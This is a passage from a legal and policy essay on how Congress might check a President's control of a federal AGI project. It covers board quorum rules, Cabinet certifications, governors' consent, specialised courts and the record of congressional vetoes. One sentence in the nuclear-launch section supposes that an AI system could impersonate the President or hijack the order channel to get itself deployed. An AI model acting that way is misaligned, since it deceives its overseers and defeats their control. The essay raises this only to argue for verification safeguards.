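The justices also argued about the Sinking Fund Commission, which the First Congress created in 1790 to buy back federal debt. Its members were the Vice President, the Chief Justice, the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and the Attorney General. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the commission at least partly independent, because the President could not dismiss the Vice President or the Chief Justice. Roberts replied that the President could have removed both from the commission, even if they kept their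 main jobs. Sotomayor answered that there was no evidence any President had done so, and that no President could have appointed a second Chief Justice to fill the empty seat.

The commission's voting rule is more useful to someone drafting an AGI law than the argument about dismissal. A purchase of debt needed the approval of three of the five members and the President. In 1792 the four members present split evenly over how to read the law, and they had to ask for the opinion of the fifth, Chief Justice John Jay, who was away hearing cases. So the First Congress was willing to make a financial decision depend on both the President and other officials. The precedent is modest, since the President could dismiss three of the five members and the subject was debt rather than defence. But it suggests that whether Congress can require the President to get other officials' agreement is a separate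 question from whether it can protect those officials from dismissal.

### Justice Gorsuch's warning and the dissent

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought that stopping there would be a grave mistake, because presidents would gain the rule-making powers meant for independent agencies and could use several agencies together. He suggested that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from another and a prosecution based on a rule from a third. He wanted courts to enforce the limits on how much lawmaking Congress may hand over.

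The same thing could happen to an AGI board. If Congress let the board both write and apply the safety tests, a President who replaced its members would gain control of the tests. Congress would do better to put the most important tests in the statute.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves Congress and the President to settle how officers can be removed. Its text gives the President no general power to remove them. Alexander Hamilton, while urging the states to ratify the Constitution, wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed to remove officers as well as to appoint them. Sotomayor read the debate of 1789 as settling only that the Senate had no part in removals, not that Congress could never limit the reasons for them. She accepted that officials should answer to the President but thought impartiality and stability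 matter too.

Her best practical point was that a rule reserving board seats for the other party is easy to evade if the President can dismiss everyone who fills them. When the Court ruled, the trade commission had two members left, both Republicans.

Even the dissenters might not have protected every AGI board. Sotomayor said in a footnote that the courts could still intervene, despite the old precedent, if Congress kept the President from performing his own constitutional role in areas such as war or foreign affairs. A board with power over battlefield systems would have been open to challenge even before June 2026.

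### Whether an AGI board could copy the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the protection from dismissal that Congress gave the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In August 2025 the President had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while her case continued, because the statute entitled her to notice and a chance to respond. It has not decided whether the President had good cause to dismiss her. The majority also held that the protection itself was constitutional, although the President's lawyers had not challenged it.

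Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on the history of central banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Private stockholders controlled the First Bank's directors and chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Hamilton had argued that a bank under public direction would give in to "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin its credit. Roberts thought the Federal Reserve, though much more powerful, followed the same principle of keeping monetary policy out of politics.

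Hamilton's reasoning fits AGI rather well. A governing party would be tempted to use the project's systems to win elections, and voters who merely suspected this might stop trusting the results. But the Court did not say that every function open to political abuse may have independent managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that, for other officials, the justices might look for a Founding-era precedent that justifies independence.

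An AGI board would struggle to find an early precedent. The Sinking Fund Commission is the obvious candidate, but Roberts has rejected it as evidence for protection from dismissal. The early government's closest equivalent to an AGI project, if any, was probably making weapons, and the national armouries belonged to the War Department, which answered to the President. The Atomic Energy Commission is a far better match. Congress put it in charge of nuclear research and weapons production in 1946, and the President could dismiss its five civilian members only for cause. But that was a century and a half after the First Bank, and Roberts gave long modern practice little weight in the trade commission case.

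Congress could not easily use the exception for an AGI project either. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy. Congress might instead copy the First Bank and create an AGI company whose private shareholders elected most of the directors. But investors would then control the project instead of the President, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about a few people holding too much power.

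The exception also rests on only five votes. Only Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have decided the question. The Congressional Research Service notes that she saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. A drafter should assume that the President can fire the members of an AGI board at will.

### A bipartisan board that the President can dismiss

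Dismissing a board member does not give the President that member's vote. The Congressional Research Service lists two kinds of rule that Congress still appears able to use. A quorum rule stops a board from acting unless a minimum number of members take part. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority to approve a decision. On a board divided between the parties, the President's party usually has one more seat than the other, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the minority party.

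Suppose the AGI board has five members, three from the President's party and two from the other. The President wants to deploy a system that searches Americans' data for threats. The three members from the President's party support it, and the President dismisses the other two for opposing it. Whether the deployment can go ahead depends on a few words in the statute.

| What the statute requires | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals |
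|---|---|---|
| A majority of those voting | Approved, 3–2 | Approved, 3–0 |
| Two-thirds of the members in office | Blocked, with three votes of the four needed | Approved, with three votes of the two needed |
| Four votes | Blocked | Blocked, because only three members remain |
| A majority, with at least four members present | Approved, unless both opponents stay away | Blocked, because the board has no quorum |

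Under the first two rules, dismissing members either makes no difference or gives the President the result. Under the last two, the President must fill a seat, which normally requires Senate consent. A fixed number therefore protects the board much better than a fraction of the remaining members. The trade commission could keep working with two members because its rules base the quorum on the number of commissioners in office. The National Labor Relations Board, which needs three members for a quorum, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after the President dismissed one and left it with two.

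Courts have enforced such rules strictly. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members of the labour board could not decide cases under a statute that required three, although they had already decided almost 600.

The President would need only one replacement to reach four votes. The limit on party seats would rule out another member of the President's party, but not an independent or a friendly member of the opposition. A Senate controlled by the President's party could confirm such a candidate quickly. To prevent this, Congress might let the opposition's leaders recommend candidates, but the President could ignore their list.

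A Senate controlled by the other party could refuse to confirm anyone to the board. The Congressional Research Service points out that withholding consent could deny a board its quorum. A Senate majority could then effectively block every deployment by leaving seats empty. This would be lawful because the Constitution gives the Senate alone the power to confirm. Choosing among deployments would be harder this way than with a legislative veto, but the Senate could demand promises from a nominee about how the board would work.

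The statute should also say that acting members may not vote on deployments. The general law on vacancies does not let the President name acting members to a board that runs an independent agency, but that exclusion might not cover a board inside the Energy Department. The President can also fill seats temporarily without the Senate during a long recess, but under *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) the Senate can prevent that by holding brief sessions every few days.

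It is well settled that Congress can set a quorum for a board it creates, but less certain that it can require votes from both parties before the executive branch may act. The Federal Election Commission has worked this way since the 1970s, with six members, no more than three from one party, and four votes needed for most important decisions. But Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning against an executive subject to the "control and co-operation of others", and a President could argue that a four-vote rule has exactly that effect. The Congressional Research Service says, however, that the Court has never questioned generally applicable rules about how agencies must act, though a four-vote rule for one board, written to restrain one President's programme, is less general. The rule would be most open to challenge if applied to battlefield systems.

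The rule has a drawback, because a board without a quorum can't approve anything. If the President dismissed two members and the Senate refused to confirm replacements, the project could not deploy even a badly needed defensive system. That risk would give the President a reason not to dismiss members, which would restore some of the job security that the Court removed. But this works only if the statute forbids deployment until the board approves. If the statute let the project deploy unless the board objected, a President could dismiss enough members to prevent a quorum and then deploy whatever he wanted.

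### Two Cabinet officers and the nuclear precedent

The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that advisers may try to change a President's mind about whether to launch nuclear weapons, but even the Secretary of Defense has no role in the process except to give advice if asked.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring two certifications before the military could carry out an order to use nuclear weapons first. The Secretary of Defense would certify that the order came from the President, and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack, when there might be only minutes to respond.

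Betts and Waxman wanted to stop a President who acted without proper advice, but also to avoid a crisis in which officers disobeyed a lawful order because it seemed irrational to them. Neither official would judge whether a nuclear strike was wise. Officers would know to obey an order that came with both certificates, and would have a clear legal reason to refuse one that did not. A second signature would also guard against a forged order from a hacker or a rogue aide.

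Their last reason applies especially to AGI. A capable AI system might be able to imitate the President's voice or break into the channel that carries orders, perhaps to get itself deployed. Requiring two officials to confirm the order in person would make that harder. A President would have little reason to object if the officials only checked that the order was genuine.

The legal certificate is more of a restraint. Betts and Waxman acknowledged that people would attack it as interference with the commander in chief, but answered that it ensures the President's commands are properly carried out. Their answer works for the Defense Secretary's certificate but less well for the Attorney General's, since a refusal would stop a genuine command. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System (2017)* opposed any change, arguing that the existing system had helped deter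 the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* describes the two certificates as extra layers of verification, a modest role compared with that of bills requiring a declaration of war.

For an AGI project, Congress could require the Energy Secretary to certify that a system had passed its tests and the Attorney General to certify that the planned use was legal. Congress often gives duties to particular officers, and it already requires the Attorney General to approve each application for a foreign intelligence wiretap. Such a requirement would have a strong constitutional basis for most domestic uses, but it would be a weak check because the President can dismiss both officers.

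Shared approval would still have some value. In 1833 President Andrew Jackson wanted to move the government's money out of the Second Bank, but the law gave that decision to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane. Duane refused to give the order or to resign, so Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order within days. The Senate later censured Jackson and rejected Taney for the post, but by then the government had stopped depositing its money in the bank.

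A modern President could move just as fast by naming an acting secretary. Congress could slow this down by letting only a Senate-confirmed officer sign, and by giving the signature no effect until that officer has held the post for, say, sixty days. If the statute also required that Congress be told of any refusal to sign, members would learn of the dispute before the deployment. Such delays would be harder to defend in wartime, but an exception for enemy attacks, like the one in the nuclear proposal, would help.

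### Whether the President could overrule a refusal without dismissing anyone

Jackson evidently believed that he needed an order from a Treasury Secretary and could not give it himself. If he was right, a President who wanted a deployment that the officer refused to approve would have to dismiss the officer publicly and find a replacement willing to sign. If the President may sign in the officer's place, the officer's approval is only advisory.

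The Supreme Court did not have to decide this in *Slaughter*, because the President had dismissed the commissioner. Some of Roberts's reasoning favours the President. He wrote that the President's assistants would destroy the unity of the executive branch if they could use the President's power against his wishes. But he offered dismissal as the remedy, and Presidents would need it much less if they could make every officer's decision themselves.

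*Myers*, the case that Roberts relied on most, is more helpful to Congress on this point. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former President, wrote that a law might assign a duty so specifically to one officer that it was open to question whether the President could overrule the officer's decision in a particular case. But he added that the President could dismiss the officer afterwards for deciding badly. Sotomayor's dissent quotes Thomas Jefferson, who said as President that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with certain decisions of the Comptroller of the Treasury.

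Supporters of the unitary executive can reply that Taft only raised a question and that Jefferson was describing an unusual office. They can also cite a February 2025 executive order that makes the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. A President who had declared a deployment legal might tell the Attorney General that the certificate was now a formality.

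President Bush's secret surveillance programme depended on regular certificates of legality from the Attorney General. In March 2004, John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of Comey's. He dismissed nobody, but he agreed to changes after Comey, the head of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign. No statute required the certificate, so the episode does not settle what a President may do when a statute requires one. It does suggest that a refusal can influence a President even when he can bypass it, as long as the officials who refuse are willing to resign and he needs them to stay.

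Here too, Congress can improve its position by withholding authority and money for a deployment until the officer's signed consent is on file. To rule for the President, a court would then have to hold part of the statute unconstitutional rather than read the statute as allowing him to step in. If the dispute never reached a court, though, the Justice Department's advice would probably decide it.

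### A governor, or several states

The President can't dismiss a governor, and Congress has sometimes made federal decisions depend on a governor's consent, most clearly in the law on tribal casinos. A tribe generally may not open a casino on land that the government took into trust for it after October 1988. The Secretary of the Interior may make an exception if the casino would benefit the tribe without harming its neighbours, but only if the state's governor agrees.

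Tribes have challenged this rule in two federal appeals courts and lost. In *Confederated Tribes of Siletz Indians v. United States* (1997), the governor of Oregon had refused to agree to a casino near Salem. The Ninth Circuit held that the rule did not give Congress new power or make the governor a federal officer. In *Lac Courte Oreilles Band v. United States* (2004), three Wisconsin tribes wanted to convert a dog-racing track into a casino, and the governor refused after federal officials had found in the tribes' favour. The Seventh Circuit treated the governor's agreement as a condition that Congress had written into the law, much as Congress had once made farm regulations depend on the votes of farmers.

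Congress has also given a group of states a say. A 1980 law created an eight-member council, with two members from each of four north-western states, to plan the region's electricity supply. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, must generally follow the council's plan, and it needs an Act of Congress to buy a large new source of power that does not fit the plan. Home builders challenged the council because the President did not appoint its members. In *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning Council* (1986), the Ninth Circuit upheld the council over one judge's dissent. It reasoned that the members held their posts under an agreement between the states, which Congress had approved, and were not federal officers.

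These rulings would support an AGI statute that required the consent of the governor whose state hosted the data centre, or of a council appointed by several governors. The Supreme Court declined to review any of the three cases. But they concerned casinos and electricity, which states have always regulated, and a court could decide that the same reasoning doesn't apply to a system that defends military networks. Requiring a governor's consent to build a data centre would be easier to defend than requiring it for each use of the systems inside.

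Opponents would rely on *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Court struck down a law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Court's main objection was that Congress had given orders to state officials, which wouldn't apply to a governor who is free to decline consent. But Justice Scalia added that the law had transferred the President's job to thousands of local officers whom the President could not control. After *Slaughter*, a court might take that objection more seriously. Defenders answer that the governor carries out no federal law, since the governor can only withhold consent and federal officials do everything else.

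In 1952 Congress required a governor's consent before the National Guard could be called to active duty outside a war or national emergency. In the 1980s some governors used this power to oppose the President's foreign policy, refusing to send their troops to train in Central America. Congress responded in 1986 by barring refusals based on the place or purpose of training abroad, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). The Court did not have to decide whether the original consent rule was valid, but that rule had lasted for more than thirty years.

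Requiring a governor's consent would be a real check, but perhaps a weak one. The project could choose a site in a state whose governor supported the President, or offer jobs and cheap electricity in return for approval. A governor would also have few staff who could evaluate an AI system. A council appointed by several governors of different parties would be harder to win over and could hire its own experts. Congress would have to name the states in the statute so that the project couldn't change who approves it by moving its computers.

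### A judge

Federal judges are the officials best protected from dismissal, because they keep their posts until they die, resign or are impeached and convicted. The executive already needs their consent for many acts, such as searching a house. The closest model for a secret AGI project is the special court that approves foreign intelligence wiretaps. The Chief Justice chooses its members from sitting federal judges. They usually hear only the government's side, in secret, and decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

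Defendants argued that this was not proper work for judges, because nobody opposed the government in court. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Cavanagh* (1987). Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, compared the applications to ordinary warrant requests, which judges have always decided after hearing only one side.

But the Constitution limits the courts to judicial work. In 1792 Congress asked federal judges to assess pension claims from wounded veterans, subject to review by the Secretary of War. In what became known as *Hayburn's Case*, several judges refused because they thought Congress could not give them a task outside the judicial power or let an executive official revise their decisions. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials, but repeated that Congress generally may not give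 judges executive or administrative duties.

A statute that required a judge to decide whether a deployment was "safe and in the national interest" would probably break this rule, since that is a question of policy. Congress would have to give the judge questions a court could answer from evidence, such as whether the project had run the required tests, whether the results were within the statutory limits, and whether the planned use was on a permitted list. A judge who found these conditions met would have to approve the deployment, even if it seemed reckless.

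A judge might refuse to take part even if the question were narrow. A warrant concerns an identifiable person's rights, and that person may be able to challenge it later at a trial. If the project wanted to let a system run research on its own successor, there would be no suspect and probably no trial, and a judge might decide that this was supervision of a government laboratory. A system that searched Americans' data would be easier to bring before a court, because a search affects the people whose data it covers.

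The surveillance court refused almost none of the government's applications in its first two decades. Its defenders say that officials prepared their cases carefully because they knew a judge would read them. An AGI statute could make the review more demanding by requiring that a lawyer with a security clearance argue against each deployment and have technical experts and direct access to the system. In 2015 Congress told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in some important cases, but they advise the court and do not have to oppose the government.

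Congress could try to combine a judge's independence with a board's expertise by creating a specialised AI court, whose members served fixed terms and knew the technology. It would resemble the Tax Court, and *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect the judges of such courts from dismissal. Sotomayor asked in dissent why they should be exempt from dismissal by the President, given that the majority treats the decisions of agency judges as executive. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, a President who lost a case in the AI court might dismiss the judge and apply again.

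## How approval and disapproval schemes have worked since 1983

Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has relied on lawful substitutes, but people disagree about whether these restrain a President in practice. A President could ignore an approval rule even if the courts would uphold it. Jonathan Zasloff, in Legal Planet, expects a President's own party to have enough votes to block almost any veto override. Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) counter in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* that Congress has repeatedly recovered power it had handed over. Most of the evidence comes from disapproval rules, because Congress has seldom required the executive branch to get approval before acting.

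### Overturning regulations

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn an agency's new rule by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the agency may not then issue substantially the same rule unless Congress specifically authorises it.

By 11 December 2025, Congress had overturned 42 rules this way. President Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, according to Ballotpedia (2025), 16 in his first term and 22 in the first year of his second. George W. Bush signed one in 2001, and Joe Biden signed three in June 2021.

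Almost all the rules Congress overturned came from the previous President's agencies. One exception was a 2017 consumer finance rule, but President Obama had appointed the head of the agency that wrote it. Wolfensberger, who writes about Congress for The Hill, notes that disapproval resolutions succeed when one party holds both chambers and the presidency.

Congress has had little success overturning a sitting President's own rules. Obama and Biden vetoed resolutions against their administrations' rules, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. In 2020 a Republican Senate and a Democratic House voted to overturn a Trump administration rule that made it harder for defrauded students to get their loans canceled. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

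A similar law for AGI deployments would mostly help a new President undo a predecessor's decisions. Since a new President could order the project to switch the system off anyway, a disapproval resolution would add only a ban on deploying a similar system later.

### Arms sales before and after the veto

Congress has tried much more often to stop arms sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2024) lists 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions against them since 1974. Until 1986 the law gave Congress a legislative veto by concurrent resolution. Both chambers voted on only one of those concurrent resolutions. In 1981 the House voted 301–111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate narrowly allowed the sale after President Reagan made written commitments about it. Congress never completed a veto, but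 having the power to veto helped it get those commitments.

In February 1986 Congress replaced its veto over arms sales with a joint resolution. Within three months, both houses had voted to block Reagan's proposed sale of three kinds of missile to Saudi Arabia, the Senate by 73–22 and the House by 356–62. Those votes would have stopped the sale under the old procedure, if it had still been valid. Under the new one, Reagan could veto the resolution. He did so and promised to leave out the Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the sale. The Senate then voted 66–34 to override him, one vote short of two-thirds, and the other missiles went to Saudi Arabia.

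Only one joint resolution against an arms sale has become law, a 1985 measure that delayed a sale to Jordan. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) concludes that Congress has never blocked a sale by joint resolution but has influenced the timing and contents of some.

The President can also avoid the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed 22 resolutions against them in one day and the House passed three of those, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration later used this exception for sales to Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026 the Trump administration used it for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

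Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes that arms sales should require a joint resolution of approval. A sale then couldn't proceed unless Congress approved it, but a President could still avoid this requirement if the law kept a broad emergency exception. An AGI statute with an exception that the President can use freely would have the same weakness.

### Emergencies, the border wall and tariffs

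Congress has also struggled to end national emergencies. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the one President Trump declared to pay for a border wall with defence money. Twelve Republican senators supported the resolution. Trump vetoed it, and the House voted 248–181 to override, well short of two-thirds. Congress passed another resolution that autumn, and he vetoed that too.

A joint resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. When President Biden signed it, he had already announced that the emergency would end the following month.

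The emergency law provides for a prompt vote, but each chamber can change its own procedure. In March 2025 House leaders wanted to avoid a vote on a resolution to end the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada. The House agreed not to count the remaining days of that year's session as calendar days, so the deadline for a vote never arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* describes how the Speaker kept the resolution off the floor until February 2026. The House then passed it, and the Senate sent it to a committee. Eight days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs.

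In September 2026 the President imposed new tariffs on Canada under a law nearly a century old. *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) reported that individual senators can't force a vote under that law. An AGI project could likewise use an older statute with weaker controls, so an approval rule should cover all the project's major deployments, whichever law the President relies on.

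### The Iran war resolution was concurrent

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has both an approval rule and a disapproval rule. A President who starts fighting without authorisation must stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. The Resolution also lets Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but most lawyers think that power has been void since *Chadha*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 3 June the House voted 215–208 for H.Con.Res. 86, which directed the President to withdraw American forces from the fighting. The President could not veto it because it was a concurrent resolution, though Dreeben and colleagues mistakenly wrote that a veto would keep it from becoming law.

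Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that, among war resolutions, the House guarantees a quick vote only on concurrent ones, because Congress created a fast route for joint resolutions only in the Senate. House members who wanted to get past their leaders therefore had to use a concurrent resolution, even though it is weaker.

The Senate adopted the resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with two Republicans absent. It was the first time both chambers had used a concurrent resolution to direct a President to withdraw forces under the 1973 law. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) calls it the first time they had directed a withdrawal under that law, but they had passed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, both of which President Trump vetoed.

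The White House replied that H.Con.Res. 86 had no legal force and that the fighting had ended with a ceasefire in April. A day after the vote, the President berated Republican senators at the Capitol. That night the Senate rejected a nearly identical measure (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*). According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, the President later declared the ceasefire over and resumed bombing.

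In July, the House approved a resolution calling on Trump to end the Iran war, its second successful vote on the issue (Roll Call, *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House*, 2026). Later measures failed in the Senate (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026; Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026).

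| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed, 50–48 |
| 24 June | Senate | A nearly identical measure | Rejected |
| 23 July | House | Another withdrawal resolution | Passed, 214–208 |
| 24 September | Senate | H.Con.Res. 89 | Rejected, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | Rejected, 48–51 |

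Demand Progress, a campaign group, argues that H.Con.Res. 86 is binding because Congress wrote the 1973 provision to give such resolutions legal force. But the immigration law in *Chadha* was also meant to give one chamber's vote legal force, and the Court held that a statute can't do that.

The 60-day rule does not have this problem, because Congress enacted it as a law over President Nixon's veto. It still did not end the war. Just Security describes the administration as treating the later strikes as a new conflict with its own 60 days. The emergency exception suggested earlier for an AGI statute, which would let the President use a tested system for 30 days, could fail in the same way. The project might switch the system off on the 29th day and declare a new emergency on the 31st. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the total days per year that the project may use any version of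 the system.

Anderson makes a good case that even a resolution without legal force can matter. Government lawyers defend the President's power to use force partly by citing Congress's long history of not objecting, and a vote against a war by both chambers weakens that argument. The members who opposed American involvement in Yemen lost to a veto in 2019, but later got some limits on it into annual defence bills that the President needed. These measures did not, however, stop the bombing of Iran.

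### When Presidents have waited for approval

Rules that require Congress's approval have a shorter but more encouraging record. In 2006, President Bush's administration signed a trade agreement with Colombia that could take effect only if Congress passed a law. When Bush sent it to Congress in April 2008, the House voted to suspend the timetable that guaranteed a vote. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011, after Bush had left office.

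Nuclear trade with India followed a similar pattern. American law forbade most of it because India had tested nuclear weapons and did not accept international inspection of all its nuclear sites. In 2006 Congress set terms for an exception but required a later law to approve the agreement itself. The Bush administration negotiated the agreement and did not bring it into force until Congress approved it in October 2008.

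These Presidents obeyed rules much like O'Keefe's even though they wanted the agreements badly, but they also needed the law to make the agreements work. Only Congress could change the tariff rates that Colombia cared about, and American companies would not have sold reactors to India without a secure legal basis. By contrast, a finished AGI system would already belong to the government, so a President might be able to use it without anyone else's cooperation.

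Presidents have also used the wording of an approval rule against Congress. Under a 1974 law, a President who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress has not agreed within 45 days. In August 2025 the Trump administration asked to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid when the financial year had less than 45 days left. It held the money while the request was pending, and because the year would end before the 45 days did, Congress's failure to approve the cut no longer protected the spending. An AGI statute should ensure that a President cannot go ahead without Congress's approval just because a deadline has passed.

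### How committee vetoes survived

Congressional committees kept much of the power the Court had taken from them. Louis Fisher, who spent decades at the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 200 new legislative vetoes in the nine years after *Chadha* and more than 400 by 2005. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval before moving money or changing a programme.

Presidents signed these laws but objected in signing statements to the clauses requiring committee approval. In December 2011, for example, President Obama wrote that his administration would notify the committees and consider their views but would not treat their approval as necessary. Agencies often asked for the committees' approval anyway.

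Fisher's best example is NASA. Its spending law capped the money for particular programmes but let NASA exceed the caps if the appropriations committees agreed. In 1984 President Reagan said he would treat such clauses as having no legal effect. The House committee offered to remove its veto along with NASA's power to exceed the caps, but NASA would then have needed a new law for every adjustment. NASA's head, James Beggs, wrote to the committees and promised not to exceed the caps without their approval, so they kept their control without a legal veto.

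The arrangement suited both sides because NASA could adjust its budget when a project ran into trouble, and the committees did not have to write every detail into law. Beggs could have ignored the committees once, but he would have needed their help again the next year.

Arms sales work similarly. The Congressional Research Service explains that the State Department tells the foreign affairs committees about a major sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a member places a hold, the department generally does not go ahead, although the law allows it to.

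Such customs fail when the President cares more about one decision than about good relations with a committee. In March 2019 the Pentagon wanted to move $1 billion to build fencing on the Mexican border. By custom it needed the agreement of four committees. The House Armed Services Committee refused, but the Pentagon moved the money anyway. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, acknowledged that Congress might take away the Pentagon's power to move funds. Congress didn't, and the next year the Pentagon moved another $3.8 billion.

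An AGI project's director would probably respect a committee's wishes about where to build a data centre or when to buy chips, because the project would need many favours from the committee. A President who wanted to deploy a system before an election or during a war would have much less reason to defer, so custom protects Congress less on these more important decisions.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

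The closest precedent for congressional control of a secret technology is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress imposed the same duty on the Defense Department for its nuclear work.

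Unlike other joint committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, so a single group of members controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts and agreements also had to be held before the committee for a set period, unless the committee waived the wait. A court would probably object to that waiver now, because in *Hechinger* the D.C. Circuit distinguished an automatic delay from one that members of Congress could use as leverage.

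The committee learned enough to change policy without needing a veto because its members had security clearances, expert help and permission to look around. Late in 1960 some of them visited nuclear bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop someone from taking or using them. They told the new President, John F. Kennedy, and joined scientists from the weapons laboratories in pressing for electronic locks. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

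Secrecy also limited the committee, especially in its early years, when it chose not to learn how many bombs the country had because members feared a leak. That made it hard to judge whether the commission was producing too many or too few.

The committee also tended to want more nuclear technology. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee later pushed for more reactors and a nuclear navy. Its members gained influence as the programme grew. By the 1970s critics thought the committee had promoted nuclear power for too long to police its safety. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into one agency for research and another for safety. Several of the committee's strongest members then left, other committees wanted its work, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

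The special AI committee that the Center for American Progress has proposed could avoid some of these problems. If Congress gave one committee access to an AGI project's secrets, Congress could rotate that committee's members and send the project's budget to a different committee. The committee would lose some expertise with each rotation, but members who spent twenty years with the project might come to think of it as theirs.

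### Whether Congress really recovers power

Dreeben and colleagues give some strong examples of Congress getting its way. In 2011 Congress used a spending bill to restrict President Obama's transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. He thought the limits interfered with his powers, but he signed the bill to keep the government funded. The prison was still open when he left office six years later. This is probably the best evidence that Congress can restrain a President on national security, because Congress stopped him from keeping one of his main promises, to close the prison.

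The requirement to notify Congress before transferring prisoners did not always work. In 2014 Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving the required 30 days' notice. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody could undo the exchange.

In the 1980s Congress banned the Reagan administration from using appropriated money to help the Contra rebels fight in Nicaragua. White House officials secretly kept the rebels supplied with donations and profits from arms sales to Iran until late 1986, when the press exposed the arms sales and an investigation traced the money. The ban made it harder to help the Contras, but the episode shows why a spending limit is not enough for an AGI project that could find money or computers elsewhere.

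In other cases Congress recovered a power that the President no longer needed much:

- In 1976 it ended four old emergencies, which had kept some 470 provisions available to Presidents, through a law that the House had passed by 388–5.
- In 2023 it ended the COVID-19 emergency a month early.
- In a defence bill for 2026 it repealed two authorisations for wars against Iraq, long after the government they were aimed at had fallen.

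The 2026 dispute over the Department of Homeland Security was closer to a real contest. Senate Democrats refused to fund the department unless the administration accepted limits on immigration enforcement. Funding stopped for 76 days, and Congress eventually funded the rest of the department without imposing the limits. The dispute showed that even a minority can slow the President down, as Dreeben and colleagues argue, but slowing one agency is much easier than stopping a system that already works.

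These examples rebut Justice Gorsuch's stronger claim that power "may prove almost impossible" to retrieve, but they don't show that Congress can retrieve it quickly when the President is determined to keep it. Congress did best when the action was hard to hide, such as moving prisoners, or when the President needed a bill passed. A project that ran a system in its own data centre might be able to deploy it without doing anything so visible or needing a new bill.

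### Who could sue

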